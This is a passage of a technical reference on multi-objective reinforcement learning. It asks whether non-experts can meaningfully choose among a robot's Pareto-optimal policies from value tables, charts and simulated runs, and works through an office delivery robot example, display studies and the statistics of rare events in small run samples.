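# Can people meaningfully choose among robot policies from simulated trajectories?

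## What is a person choosing between when a robot has several optimal policies?

A robot that works around people usually has several conflicting goals. A delivery robot in an office building should arrive quickly, avoid hitting things and stay out of rooms where it would disturb somebody, but the quickest route may run through those rooms. Engineers commonly settle such conflicts in advance by combining all the goals into one score and training the robot to maximise it. Multi-objective reinforcement learning methods instead keep a separate score for each goal while a machine learns by trial and error. Many of these methods compute a collection of ways to behave and leave the final choice to a person.

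The choice may fall to an engineer, a city council, or a non-expert, meaning someone who will use or live with the robot but has no training in robotics or optimisation. Whether a non-expert can choose well depends first on what the alternatives are. They are policies, which are easy to mistake for routes on a map or single journeys.

### Policies, runs and values

A policy is a rule that tells the robot what to do in each state. For a delivery robot, a state might be its position and speed, and part of the rule might be to slow down before the stretch with the boxes. A trajectory, or run, is the sequence of states and actions that results from following a policy from start to finish, either in the real world or in a simulator. The same policy can produce different runs because chance plays a part. In *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan,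 2020), an office robot has some probability of colliding whenever it drives at full speed past obstacles, so two runs of one policy can differ in whether the robot hits anything.

An objective is one measured goal. Travel time and collisions have obvious units, but intrusiveness does not. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore told people how many places along its route the robot would intrude on, and how badly, rather than giving a total of penalty points, which would have no well-defined meaning to them.

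A policy's value vector is its expected total on each objective, averaged over all the runs it could produce. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, write it as

V(π) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

where π is the policy, each r is a list of rewards with one entry per objective, E stands for the average over everything chance might do, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For a delivery, which has a definite end, one can drop γ and simply add things up.

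The example below uses the same office robot, with made-up numbers. P1 drives at full speed through two private rooms. P2 takes the same route but slows down near obstacles. P3 takes the public corridor instead, and P4 also takes the corridor but moves very slowly past everything. Lower is better in every column.

| Policy | Minutes | Expected bumps per run | Private rooms entered | Cost at $10 a bump | Cost at $30 a bump |
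|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 6 | 0.8 | 2 | $18.00 | $34.00 |
| P2 | 8 | 0.3 | 2 | $15.00 | $21.00 |
| P3 | 10 | 0.3 | 0 | $13.00 | $19.00 |
| P4 | 14 | 0.05 | 0 | $14.50 | $15.50 |

(Both cost columns also charge $1 a minute and $2 a room.)

One policy dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. For example, P3 would dominate a policy that took 11 minutes, bumped into things 0.3 times and entered one room, so nobody would need to consider that policy. None of the four policies in the table dominates another. Each policy takes longer than the one above it, so a lower row can't dominate a higher one. A higher row can't dominate a lower one either, because P1 has more bumps than any other policy, P2 enters rooms that P3 and P4 avoid, and P3 has more bumps than P4. All four are therefore Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other available policy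 dominates them. Together they form the Pareto set, and their value vectors form the Pareto front.

An optimal policy can still do badly on one measure. P1 bumps into something almost once per delivery, but it counts as optimal because no other policy is as fast.

### From four policies to one

Getting down to a single policy takes a utility function, a rule that turns results on several objectives into one score for how much a person likes them. The simplest kind is a weighted sum. The person (or somebody acting for them) attaches a weight to each objective, and the score is the total. Dollar prices do the same job, with cost in place of liking:

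cost = (price of a minute × minutes) + (price of a bump × bumps) + (price of a room × rooms)

Each of the four policies is the cheapest at some set of prices. At $1 a minute, $10 a bump and $2 a room, P3 has the lowest total cost, $13. Raising only the price of a bump, to $30, makes P4 cheapest at $15.50. If a bump costs $10 and a room costs 50 cents, P2 is cheapest at $12. If the price of a bump then falls to $2, P1 is cheapest at $8.60.

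Some preferences don't fit this formula. Suppose a fifth policy took 13 minutes with 0.2 bumps and no rooms. It would be Pareto-optimal, since it is faster than P4 and bumps less than P3. But no set of prices would make it the cheapest, because P3 is cheaper whenever a bump costs less than $30, and P4 is cheaper whenever a bump costs more than about $6.70. Yet it is the best choice for a person who wants as few bumps as possible in an average of at most 13 minutes. Hayes and colleagues call the policies that are best under some set of weights the convex hull, which can be smaller than the Pareto set. So a method that searches only with weighted sums can miss the policy a person would prefer.

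An average of 0.3 bumps per run doesn't describe any single run, because each run has a whole number of bumps. Hayes and colleagues distinguish a person who cares about results over many runs from one who cares about each run, using the example of a commuter. If the employer is relaxed about starting times, early days make up for late ones and the average matters, but if the employer fines every late arrival, the commuter cares about each day. If utility is a weighted sum of the objectives, the two people want the same policy, but under other utility functions they may want quite different ones.

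### Before, after or during

A person's preference has to enter the process at some point, and *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023) lists three options: before, during or after the computer's search for policies.

If a person sets the weights beforehand, the search returns one policy and nobody has to compare several. But the weights are hard to set. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) steer a real robot with a list of weights between 0 and 1 for things like efficiency, speed and distance from people. They consider these numbers hard for users to specify and interpret, so they let users speak in ordinary sentences, which language models translate into weights.

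Weights are awkward partly because changing one may not change the robot's behaviour in proportion, as the delivery robot shows. If a minute costs $1 and a room costs $2, P3 is the cheapest policy at any bump price up to $16, and P4 is the cheapest above that. Doubling the price of a bump from $7 to $14 in the hope of a gentler robot therefore leaves the policy unchanged, while raising it from $15 to $17 switches the robot to P4 and adds four minutes to the average delivery. Hayes and colleagues make the general point with a power plant, where doubling the weight on output need not double the output. Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026) warn in *Objective-Behavior Alignment* that a small change in the weights can produce drastically different behaviour after the robot is retrained.

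The second possibility is to choose from the finished set. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) calls this the decision support scenario and reserves it for cases where specifying the weights, or even the form of the utility function, is infeasible throughout. The person's utility function is then only implicit in what they pick. In *Multi-Objective Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control*, Wan, Zhang and Song (2020) describe how a government could choose this way during an epidemic. They compute the best policy for each of a range of weights, simulate each policy many times, and show the policymaker the average course of infections and economic cost, with uncertainty bands. The proposal for a corridor robot is the same, though the setting is very different.

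The computer can instead ask the person questions during the search, such as which of two candidate policies they prefer, and use the answers to decide where to search next. For example, *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) includes a study in which participants balanced realism against vivid colour in AI-generated magazine covers, giving different types of feedback to reach an editorial goal that the researchers had set. With this approach, the person never has to review the complete set of optimal policies, but the ones they see depend on their early answers, which they may have given before they understood the problem.

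Choosing from a finished set of policies can reveal that the objectives used to compute them need to change. Hayes and colleagues describe a city that treats pollution as a single objective for its traffic control, computes its policies, and then discovers from a map that some of them make the air around a school bad. The sensible response is to split the pollution objective in two and compute the policies again.

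### Why let people choose last?

Research has mostly focused on computing the whole set of optimal policies, according to *Closing the Intent-to-Behavior Gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic* (2025), which itself argues for designing the utility function first. The usual argument for computing the whole set is that it informs the person choosing. Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé (2022), in *Pareto Conditioned Networks*, hold that reviewing all the available policies "greatly simplifies the task of the decision maker", since the consequences of each choice are clear in advance. A person who changes their mind can switch to another policy without new training. *PA2D-MORL* (2026) similarly argues that users who can see the set are free to select what suits them.

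Hayes and colleagues also argue that engineers shouldn't settle important matters by tuning a single score, because they would have to guess both other people's preferences and how the robot will respond to the tuning. In their example, a household robot has destroyed a vase. A robot with a single score can explain that it didn't swerve because swerving would have lowered its score by 3.451. A robot with separate objectives can explain that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of running into the family dog by 0.5%. The owner may then doubt that estimate, or accept it and decide that saving the vase was worth the risk of slightly inconveniencing the dog.

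This is a good argument for keeping the objectives apart, but it is weaker support for the claim that choosing becomes simple. The vase story has only two alternatives and a Pareto set may have hundreds, so a table with four rows can make choosing look easier than it is. In *Navigating Trade-offs*, Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024) accept that the set makes trade-offs explicit but conclude that decision makers "must still exert considerable cognitive effort" to navigate it, and more if they lack clear preferences. Their response was to group similar policies into clusters. The set also tends to grow with the number of objectives. In their 2023 survey, Osika and colleagues put its size on the order of hundreds for five objectives, and regard even the sets for three or four objectives as potentially overwhelming. Mone and colleagues obtained 80 policies for a simulated running robot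 with two objectives and 160 for a hopping one with three.

Neither side of this disagreement is based on observing non-experts choose. Reymond and colleagues use their remark to motivate an algorithm, which they score by how closely its policies approach the true Pareto front. Osika and colleagues use theirs to motivate decision aids. The "decision maker" in both is often a professional who runs a reservoir or plans a treatment, has time to study the options and knows what the columns mean. A person whose office is getting a delivery robot has less time and less expertise.

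### Five tests of a meaningful choice

Almost anyone can pick a row from a table, so the fact that people make a choice is little evidence that the choice is meaningful. The rest of this reference counts a choice as meaningful to the extent that it passes five tests, which were devised for this reference and are not an established instrument.

1. The person can tell the policies apart. Given whatever the display offers, they can say that P2 enters private rooms and P3 doesn't, or that P4 is the slow one. Somebody who can't do this is guessing, however confident they feel.

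2. The person picks the policy that fits their preference. Researchers can check this most easily when they assign the preference themselves, for instance as a price list, because there is then a right answer. With bumps at $10 and rooms at $2 it is P3, and a blind guess among the four finds it a quarter of the time. The size of a mistake matters as well: P4 costs this person $1.50 more than P3, while P1 costs $5 more. With people's own preferences there is no answer key, and a researcher has to fall back on indirect signs.

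3. The person notices when an offered policy does not fit. Somebody for whom a bump costs $30 should object if the robot arrives with P3. This is harder than picking from a list, since the better policy may not be in view. Sukkerd and colleagues built their 2020 experiment around a task of this kind. Participants received a price list and one proposed route, and had to judge whether it was the best available. In half of the scenarios the robot had planned with different priorities. The mixture is necessary, because a person who approves of everything looks perfectly competent for as long as every offer is a good one.

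4. The person chooses the same way when the order or the display changes. If P1 wins when the table starts with the fastest policy and P4 wins when it starts with the gentlest, the layout has done the choosing. The test is only fair when both displays carry the same information. A person who moves from P1 to P3 after a simulated run shows the robot brushing past somebody's desk has learned something, and ought to be free to move.

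5. The person is still content when the real robot acts. The simulator may be wrong about the numbers. If P3 turns out to bump into things 0.6 times per delivery in the actual building, it costs the $10-a-bump person $16, and P4 would have been the better pick at $14.50, provided its own figures hold up. Or the numbers may be right and the person may find that they mind something nobody measured, such as the noise in the corridor.

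## What do policy values tell a non-expert, and what do they leave out?

The most direct way to present a set of policies is a table with one row per policy and one column per objective. The office robot's four policies and three objectives make twelve numbers, which a patient reader can take in, but a hundred policies with five objectives make 500. In *Survey of Methods to Visualize Alternatives in Multiple Criteria Decision Making Problems*, Miettinen (2014) calls comparing such lists of values very demanding for a person without support.

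Raw policy values can be hard for a non-expert to read. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) includes a case in which software makes hiring decisions. One table reports results on eight objectives to five decimal places, under headings such as SP, OAE and CSC. A single row has −0.01126 in one column and −135.21178 in another. Training produced more than 30 policies each time, so the researchers highlighted ten in their figures: the best policy on each objective, plus a sample of others that differed from one another. The table is in an appendix meant for specialists, not job applicants, but raw value vectors look like this until someone redesigns them.

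### Dots and lines

A scatter plot uses two of the columns as its axes and shows each policy as a dot. This works well with two objectives because the trade-off appears as a curve, and a reader can see where an extra minute greatly reduces bumps and where it makes almost no difference.

Three objectives need three plots, one for each pair, and a single plot can mislead. If the office robot's minutes are plotted against its bumps, P3 looks pointless because it bumps into things as often as P2 and takes two minutes longer. P3's advantage, staying out of private rooms, appears only in the other two plots, so the reader has to find the same policy's dot in all three. Five objectives need ten plots, and eight need 28. In their 2023 survey, Osika and colleagues consider it quite challenging to follow a group of policies through so many pairs.

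A parallel coordinates plot shows all the policies and objectives in one picture. Each objective is a vertical axis, with the axes side by side, and each policy is a line that crosses every axis at its value for that objective. The reader has to learn what the patterns the lines form mean. For example, if the good end of every axis is at the top, lines that cross in an X between two axes indicate a conflict between those objectives. The reader also has to remember that each axis has its own scale. For the office robot, the full height of one axis would represent eight minutes and the full height of the next would represent three quarters of a bump, so the steepness of a line doesn't show which change matters more.

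Crowding is the bigger problem. *Visualisation with treemaps and sunbursts in many-objective optimisation* includes an example with 50 lines, most of which a reader can't tell apart. A designer can colour the line for the best policy on each objective, but Osika and colleagues warn that these extremes may not be the most suitable policies. In the office, the designer would colour P1 for speed, P4 for bumps, and P3 and P4 for privacy, but would leave P2 grey even though it suits some people best.

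### Which display helps people choose?

Experiments haven't found one type of display that is clearly best. In *Conceptual and Methodological Issues in Evaluating Multidimensional Visualizations for Decision Support*, a 2018 study, participants chose holiday packages using tables, scatter plots or parallel coordinates. They first did exercises to ensure they understood the displays. The researchers scored each choice by how consistent it was with the participant's reported preferences. The three displays were comparable on most measures. Tables had a slight advantage, in particular because people decided faster with them.

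In *Improving Visualization Design for Effective Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Dy, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022), participants used scatter plots, parallel coordinates, radar charts or heat maps (grids of coloured cells) to select the best option. Heat maps saved time, but no chart had a strong advantage in accuracy, which fits the 2018 result. Participants also seemed to consider only a limited number of dimensions, and those who often used charts did better. A non-expert with a five-column table may therefore ignore some of the columns, and may also do worse for lack of practice with charts.

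There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. First, the scores may be similar only because the measure was not sensitive enough to detect a difference, and the 2018 researchers themselves ask for more sensitive measures. Second, a policy's entry in a table is an average over many different runs, unlike the single price of a holiday package.

The display matters more for other tasks. *A Multi-task Comparative Study on Scatter Plots and Parallel Coordinates Plots* (2015) found tables better for looking up a value and parallel coordinates generally better for three other tasks. In *A Comparison of Representations for Discrete Multi-Criteria Decision Problems*, Gettinger, Kiesling and colleagues (2013) tested three ways of presenting a large set of Pareto-optimal options in a laboratory, then repeated the evaluation several weeks later. The presentation considerably influenced how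 participants searched, but apparently not how consistent they were over the longer term. Participants' opinions of the displays didn't always match the objective measures, so asking people which chart they like is a poor way to find out which one helps them choose.

A bachelor's thesis from Delft relies on that kind of question. In *RL4Water*, Tezcan (2024) asked 16 computer science students to rate six charts of policies for managing the Nile, with objectives such as reducing water shortages in Egypt and Sudan and generating electricity in Ethiopia. On a scale from 1 to 5, stacked bars scored highest for clarity (4.25) and parallel coordinates for usefulness (4.0). The spider plot scored lowest on both, at about 2.6 and 2.7. Eight students preferred to see all the policies, and eight preferred to see clusters of them.

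This is weak evidence. The students rated the charts but didn't choose a policy. There were only 16 of them, they were technically trained, and some had trouble running the program for the spider plot. The thesis also treats any F value above 1 as a significant difference between charts, which is far too lenient. Its values, 4.67 and 3.42, would pass the usual threshold of about 2.3, but that threshold assumes that different people rated each chart, and here the same students rated all of them. The chart with the best clarity score also had a serious flaw, because a tall segment meant a good result for electricity but a bad one for water shortages. Four of the students' suggestions concerned this confusion.

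Experts have fared better with specialised tools. In *Visual Analysis for Multi Attribute Choice*, Cibulski (2024) reports that domain experts found the PAVED display useful for their day-to-day decisions, with adoptions still on record after four years. But Osika and colleagues observe in their survey that most displays are for researchers and engineers, and that it is still largely an open question how to support a decision maker such as a city council.

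The closest evidence on non-experts comes from outside robotics. In *Exploring Visualization Support for Early-Career Decision Making*, Oral, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2026) studied students deciding about loans and job seekers with limited experience of the job market. At first, participants focused on what was immediate and easy to quantify, such as the monthly repayment, and overlooked long-term consequences. Tables that put the alternatives side by side led them to compare more systematically and notice criteria they had neglected. The study was exploratory, and it examined how people reasoned rather than whether they ended up with a better loan. But it suggests that a table of policies could remind an office worker who is thinking only about speed that privacy is also at stake, provided the table has a column for privacy.

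### Intrusiveness has no unit

Sukkerd and colleagues avoided penalty points for intrusiveness. A total of such points would not show which intrusions the robot makes. Suppose the designer of the office robot assigns one point each time the robot passes an open door and five points each time it enters a private room. A policy with an intrusiveness of 10 might enter two private rooms or pass ten open doors, and the difference would matter to a person who works behind one of those doors.

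Counts of events solve most of this. "Enters two private rooms and passes no open doors" needs no explanation. In their survey, Osika and colleagues ask for objectives with meaningful measures, such as the density of fine particles in the air for pollution. One drawback of counts is that one column becomes two. They also still depend partly on the designer's judgement, because somebody has to decide what qualifies as an intrusion.

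Which policies survive the search can depend on whether the designer switches from points to counts before or after it. Two policies might have the same travel time and the same number of bumps, but one enters two private rooms, for 10 penalty points, and the other passes six open doors, for 6. A search that uses points will discard the first policy as dominated. In counts, neither dominates the other, and somebody who finds passing open doors more disturbing would prefer the first. Translating the points into counts after the search makes the surviving policies easier to understand but doesn't recover the discarded one.

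### One average, two different robots

Bumps do have a natural unit, but their average can still mislead. Take three policies with the same travel time and the same number of private rooms:

| Policy | What happens | Average bumps per run | Runs with at most one bump | Runs with no bumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | One bump in 30% of runs | 0.30 | 100% | 70% |
| Q2 | Ten bumps in 3% of runs | 0.30 | 97% | 97% |
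| Q3 | One bump in 35% of runs | 0.35 | 100% | 65% |

An ordinary table of values would give Q1 and Q2 identical rows. Now consider a user who tolerates one bump in a delivery but not two. Let Z be the number of bumps in a run, and let the utility u(Z) be 1 if the run is acceptable to this user and 0 if it isn't. There are two ways to score a policy:

- The utility of the expected result, u(E[Z]), takes the average first and then applies the user's standard to it. The average is 0.3 for both Q1 and Q2, which is below the limit, so both score 1.
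- The expected utility of each run, E[u(Z)], applies the standard to every run and then takes the average. Q1 scores 1. Q2 scores 0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 0 = 0.97.

The second score is the right one for this user, who is affected by each delivery as it happens. At ten deliveries a day, Q2 would produce about one unacceptable run every three days.

Q1 isn't the safer choice for everyone. A user who can't accept any bumps, perhaps because the robot carries glassware, should prefer Q2, which has no bumps in 97% of its runs, compared with 70% for Q1. A user who simply pays $10 for each bump has no reason to prefer either, since both cost $3 per run on average. Although both policies have the same value of 0.3, the better choice could be Q1, Q2 or either, depending on a user preference that the table doesn't include.

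Q2 dominates Q3 on averages, so a search for the Pareto set would discard Q3. Yet the user who tolerates one bump would find every run of Q3 acceptable and 3% of Q2's runs unacceptable. Osika and colleagues note in their survey that when chance affects the results, the Pareto set can be incomplete for people who care about individual outcomes. No display of the remaining policies can fix that, so the search itself has to account for the spread of outcomes when it compares policies.

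For the policies that remain, the designer can show the spread of possible outcomes. Osika and colleagues say it may be useful, or even necessary, to communicate this distribution instead of a single expected value. For Q2, the designer could write, "In 97 of 100 deliveries the robot hits nothing, and in the other three it hits something ten times."

### Similar values, different driving

Even the full spread of values can leave out something a person would care about. Mone and colleagues warn that policies with distinct trajectories can look the same to a decision maker who sees only their expected values. Osika and colleagues had examined this problem in 2024, using a simulated car on a motorway.

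The car had three objectives: drive fast, avoid collisions and keep to the right. The researchers sampled 1,000 combinations of weights, estimated the values of the resulting policies from five runs each, and removed the dominated ones. That left 12 policies. All 12 avoided collisions effectively, so the remaining trade-off was between speed and keeping right. (Five runs are few for an event as rare as a collision, so the policies may differ in safety more than their values suggest.)

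The two columns of values for the twelve policies didn't reveal several habits that the researchers saw in short videos of important moments from the policies' runs. These included slowing down while changing lanes, driving close to other vehicles, and overtaking only with a great deal of room. Three notably fast policies had similar values but drove differently enough for a passenger to notice within minutes. Two overtook quickly and flexibly, while the third consistently stayed far behind the vehicle in front.

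In the same study's example, two water management policies may have similar expected returns but very different risks of disaster. Showing the spread of returns could reveal that difference if the disaster affects one of the measured objectives. It would not reveal that the car tends to hang back, because none of the three objectives measures the distance to the next vehicle. The designers could add that distance as a fourth objective, but they would have to think of it first. Adding it would also enlarge the Pareto set and widen the table, and Dy and colleagues suggest that people stop taking in new dimensions at some point.

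### Grouping policies by values and behaviour

To find such differences without comparing every policy by hand, Osika and colleagues needed a measure of behaviour. They ran each policy 50 times and kept its five most important states, those where the choice of action mattered most to later rewards. Each state was a list of numbers about nearby vehicles. They measured the distance between two policies as the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding numbers, and used the same formula for the distance between two value vectors.

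The study grouped the 12 policies by values and, separately, by behaviour using k-medoids, a standard method that picks actual policies as centres and assigns each remaining policy to the nearest one. It compared the two groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance. Most scores were close to zero, so knowing that two policies had similar values was little help in predicting whether the method would also group them together by behaviour.

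That finding is weaker than it seems, because a noisy measure of behaviour would also push the agreement towards zero. The five states describe the situations the car was in but not what it did next. The formula also pairs the two policies' states by position, so their order affects the distance. The videos are better evidence that the policies behaved differently, though only the researchers watched them.

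Their proposed method looks for groups that hold together in both respects. It adapts Pareto-Set Analysis, a technique from engineering design, and works as follows:

1. The algorithm starts with many random groupings of the policies. Each grouping must have at least two groups, and each group at least two policies.
2. It scores every grouping twice, once on values and once on behaviour. For each policy, it finds the average distance a to the other members of its own group and the average distance b to the members of the nearest other group. The policy's score is (b − a) / max(a, b). If a is 1 and b is 4, the score is 0.75. The average over all policies is the grouping's score, which runs from −1 to 1.
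3. It changes the groupings by merging groups, splitting them and recombining parts of different groupings.
4. It keeps a selection of groupings that cover the best available combinations of the two scores, and then repeats the process.

A grouping that sorts policies well by values may sort them poorly by behaviour, so the result is a Pareto set of groupings. On the motorway task, the algorithm returned ten, which means that someone who wanted help with 12 policies would have to choose among ten ways of sorting them. The researchers propose using a compromise that scores reasonably well on both values and behaviour.

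They compared the method with k-medoids in four simulated tasks, using hypervolume as the measure. Hypervolume here is the area a set of groupings covers when the two scores are the axes. Higher is better, and the maximum is 4.

| Task | Two-space method | k-medoids |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway driving | 1.73 | 1.66 |
| Robot arm | 2.46 | 2.42 |
| Mining cart | 2.61 | 2.62 |
| Lunar lander | 2.45 | 1.75 |

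The abstract reports that the method outperformed k-medoids. In the results, it won by a large margin on one task and by small margins on two, and lost narrowly on the fourth. The researchers describe the results for the robot arm and the mining cart as comparable. The paper's text lists a mountain car as one of the four tasks, but the results have the lunar lander instead. Hypervolume measures how neatly the groups separate, not whether a person understands them.

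Osika and colleagues suggest showing decision makers without technical training only one representative policy from each group, such as the one at its centre, to avoid overwhelming them. This seems sensible when the members of a group are alike. But in their own example, the compromise grouping kept the three fast policies together even though one of them hung back and the other two didn't. A person who saw a single representative of that group wouldn't learn that it contained both kinds of driving.

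The 2024 study didn't test the groupings, the videos or this advice on users. The researchers call user studies a "critical next step" and outline one. They would give participants a problem and a set of policies, add information about groups and behaviour in different formats, and see which format leads to better decisions.

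## How much of a policy can a few simulated runs show?

The best argument for showing people simulated runs is that viewers can notice anything the simulator draws, including habits no designer thought to measure, such as the way the motorway car hung back.

Some features of a policy appear in every run. P2 always goes through two private rooms and P3 never does, so one run of each shows that difference. Bumps are harder to judge because whether the robot hits something on a particular trip depends on chance. Five runs are a sample of all the runs the policy could produce, and that sample can be misleading even if the simulator matches the real building perfectly.

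### The chance of missing an event

Suppose an event happens in a run with probability p, and the runs are independent. One run misses the event with probability 1 − p, two runs both miss it with probability (1 − p)², and so on:

chance that n runs all miss the event = (1 − p)ⁿ

Q2 bumps into things ten times in 3% of its runs and hits nothing in the rest. Someone who watches five runs therefore has a 0.97⁵, or 86%, chance of seeing no collisions. They would have to watch 99 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the bad case at least once, because 0.97ⁿ first falls below 0.05 at n = 99.

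| Event happens in | Five runs miss it | Twenty runs miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of runs | 17% | 0.1% | 9 |
| 5% of runs | 77% | 36% | 59 |
| 3% of runs | 86% | 54% | 99 |
| 1% of runs | 95% | 82% | 299 |

The number in the last column is about 3 divided by p. If a delivery takes ten minutes, 99 runs last sixteen and a half hours, or 99 minutes at ten times normal speed.

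A small sample can also make a rare outcome look too common. If a ten-bump run turns up among five, such runs make up at least 20% of what the viewer sees, nearly seven times their true share of 3%.

### Comparing two policies

Take P3 and P4, and assume that no run has more than one bump. Their averages then mean that P3 bumps into something in 30% of its runs and P4 in 5%. A person watches five runs of each. The chance that exactly j of the five contain a bump is

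C(5, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)⁵⁻ʲ

where C(5, j) is the number of ways to pick j runs out of five. For example, P3 shows no bumps with probability 0.168 and P4 with probability 0.774, so both look perfect in 0.168 × 0.774, or 13%, of showings. Adding up all the combinations gives these totals: P3 shows more bumps than P4 in about 74% of showings, the two tie in 21%, and P3 shows fewer in 5%. About a quarter of viewers would therefore miss P4's main advantage, and one in twenty would see the opposite of the truth.

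Twenty runs each of P3 and P4 would be enough to rank them correctly about 98% of the time. But a P3 run takes 10 minutes and a P4 run takes 14, so watching all forty at normal speed would take eight hours.

Small samples can also make policies with the same bump rate look different. P2 and P3 both have a bump rate of 30% under the same assumption, but a viewer shown five runs of each would see different numbers of bumps 73% of the time. For P3 and P4, whose bump rates do differ, the figure is 79%. A viewer therefore learns very little from seeing more bumps in one policy's videos than in another's. The size of the gap is somewhat more informative.

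Designers can remove some of this luck by matching the runs. A simulator takes its chance events from a stream of random numbers, and a starting number called the seed determines that stream. If both policies start in the same place with the same seed, the same colleague can step out of the same door at the same moment in both videos. In the ideal case, P3 bumps into something in every situation where P4 does, so P4 never shows more bumps than P3. With five matched pairs, P3 then shows more bumps in 76% of showings and the two tie in 24%.

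Real simulators fall short of this ideal. P4 moves slowly, so it may reach the door after the colleague has gone, and from then on the two robots face different events. Giving each person and each sensor a separate stream of random numbers keeps the runs comparable for longer. But matching doesn't make rare events more likely to appear. If something happens in 3% of the matched situations, there is an 86% chance that it won't appear in any of five pairs.

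### A typical run, a random run or the worst run

A designer with room for only one video per policy has to decide which run to show.

| Run shown | P3 | P4 | Q2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | No bumps | No bumps | No bumps |
| Random | One bump in 30% of showings | One bump in 5% of showings | Ten bumps in 3% of showings |
| Worst | One bump | One bump | Ten bumps |

All three policies look equally gentle in their typical runs, because each hits nothing in most of its runs. Choosing runs at random favours no policy, but what the viewer sees depends on luck. The worst runs show how bad a run can get, but not how often bad runs happen, so P3 and P4 look the same in the bottom row even though P3 bumps into something six times as often.

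The worst run found also depends on how many runs the designer simulated. Ten runs of Q2 have only a 26% chance of including the ten-bump case, while a thousand are almost certain to include it. A policy could look safer than its rival just because the designer simulated it fewer times. A caption such as "this happened in 31 of 1,000 simulated deliveries" would address both problems, but it would bring back the kind of number that the video was supposed to replace.

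### Neighbouring policies may differ in a single state

Runs can be even less informative when two policies are close together on the Pareto front. In problems with a finite number of states and actions, such as navigating an office floor divided into squares, the possible value vectors fill a solid shape with flat sides and corners if policies may also choose actions at random. Each corner belongs to a policy that always takes the same action in the same state. Two corners are neighbours if an edge joins them.

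Li, Ju and Shroff proved in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) that neighbouring policies on the front "almost surely" differ in just one state, provided that the robot has some chance of starting in every state. "Almost surely" means that if somebody drew the problem's probabilities and rewards at random from a continuous range, the chance of drawing an exception would be zero. The result lets a computer search with little computation. With 5 states and 5 actions, a policy has only 20 possible one-state changes, compared with 3,125 policies in total.

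But people don't draw their problems at random, and Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* that exceptions arise in the highly structured problems researchers commonly use as tests, such as grids with a few whole-number rewards. In these problems, several policies may share one value vector, or a policy's value vector may lie partway along an edge. Two neighbouring corners can then belong to policies that differ in several states.

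They prove a version that survives these exceptions. If two neighbouring policies differ in m states, a chain of m steps leads from one to the other, each step changes the action in one state, and every policy along the chain is Pareto-optimal. The proof works like this:

1. Two neighbours, A and B, are both best under some shared set of weights. Adding up the objectives with those weights turns the problem into one with a single score.
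2. A and B are both optimal for that score, so in each state A's action and B's action are equally good.
3. Replacing A's action with B's in one state therefore gives a policy that is still optimal for the score. Repeating this for each state where they differ turns A into B.
4. Every policy in the chain has a value vector on the edge between A and B. A policy that dominated one of them would have to lie on the same edge. But moving along that edge always makes at least one objective worse, so no such policy exists.

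Suppose two policies for an office robot differ only when a person is standing in the copy-room doorway, where one waits and the other squeezes past. If 3% of runs reach that state, all five matched pairs of runs will be identical 86% of the time, and the viewer will reasonably conclude that the policies are the same. The difference may still matter a great deal to whoever uses the copy room. If the policies instead differ only at the junction where the robot turns towards either the private rooms or the corridor, a single pair of videos is enough to show the difference, because every run passes through that junction.

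A computer can list the states in which two such policies differ, so the designer can start the simulation in one of them instead of waiting for a run to reach it by chance. The viewer then sees the difference, but also needs to know how often that state comes up.

The theorems are less informative about the policies people would usually be offered. They cover exact solutions to finite problems, not neural networks trained separately for each set of weights. A menu also tends to contain only a sample of the front, so policies in adjacent rows of a table may be many steps apart on it.

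### A small set of runs with weights attached

Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, accept that single runs are a poor basis for comparing policies. In their example, one policy randomly produces a good or a bad run, while another always produces a mediocre one. A person who sees only one run from each can't express a preference between the policies. The researchers consider showing more random runs inadequate too, because someone who cares only about crashes would be unlikely to see one if crashes are rare.

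Their alternative presents each policy as a small set of weighted runs. The policy must be able to produce every run in the set, the weights must add up to 1, and the weighted average of the runs' results must equal the policy's value vector exactly. With k objectives, k + 1 runs are always enough, so the office robot, which has three objectives, needs at most four videos per policy.

This follows from a classical result, Carathéodory's theorem. A policy's value vector is already a weighted average over all its possible runs, with their probabilities as the weights. The set is usually enormous, but one can shrink it without changing the average:

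1. Take any k + 2 runs that have positive weights p₁, p₂ and so on. Look for numbers c₁, c₂ and so on, not all zero, that add up to zero and also give zero when each multiplies its run's results and one adds up the products.
2. The results have k entries, so this makes k equations, plus one for the sum. There are k + 2 unknowns and only k + 1 equations, all with zero on the right-hand side, so a solution always exists.
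3. Replace each weight pᵢ with pᵢ − t × cᵢ. For any t, the total weight and the average result stay the same.
4. Increase t from zero until the first weight reaches zero. Drop that run.
5. Repeat until only k + 1 runs remain.

A robot may have far too many possible runs to list, so Shao and colleagues' algorithm extends each partial run by one step, shrinks the collection back to k + 1 runs, and repeats until the runs are complete.

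Keeping the average exact doesn't keep the rare events. Consider a policy Q4 with a single objective, bumps. It has no bumps in 87% of runs, one bump in 10% and ten bumps in 3%, which averages 0.4. With one objective, two runs are enough, and the method can produce either of two sets:

| | No bumps | One bump | Ten bumps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 itself | 87% | 10% | 3% | 0.4 |
| Set A | 60% | 40% | – | 0.4 |
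| Set B | 96% | – | 4% | 0.4 |

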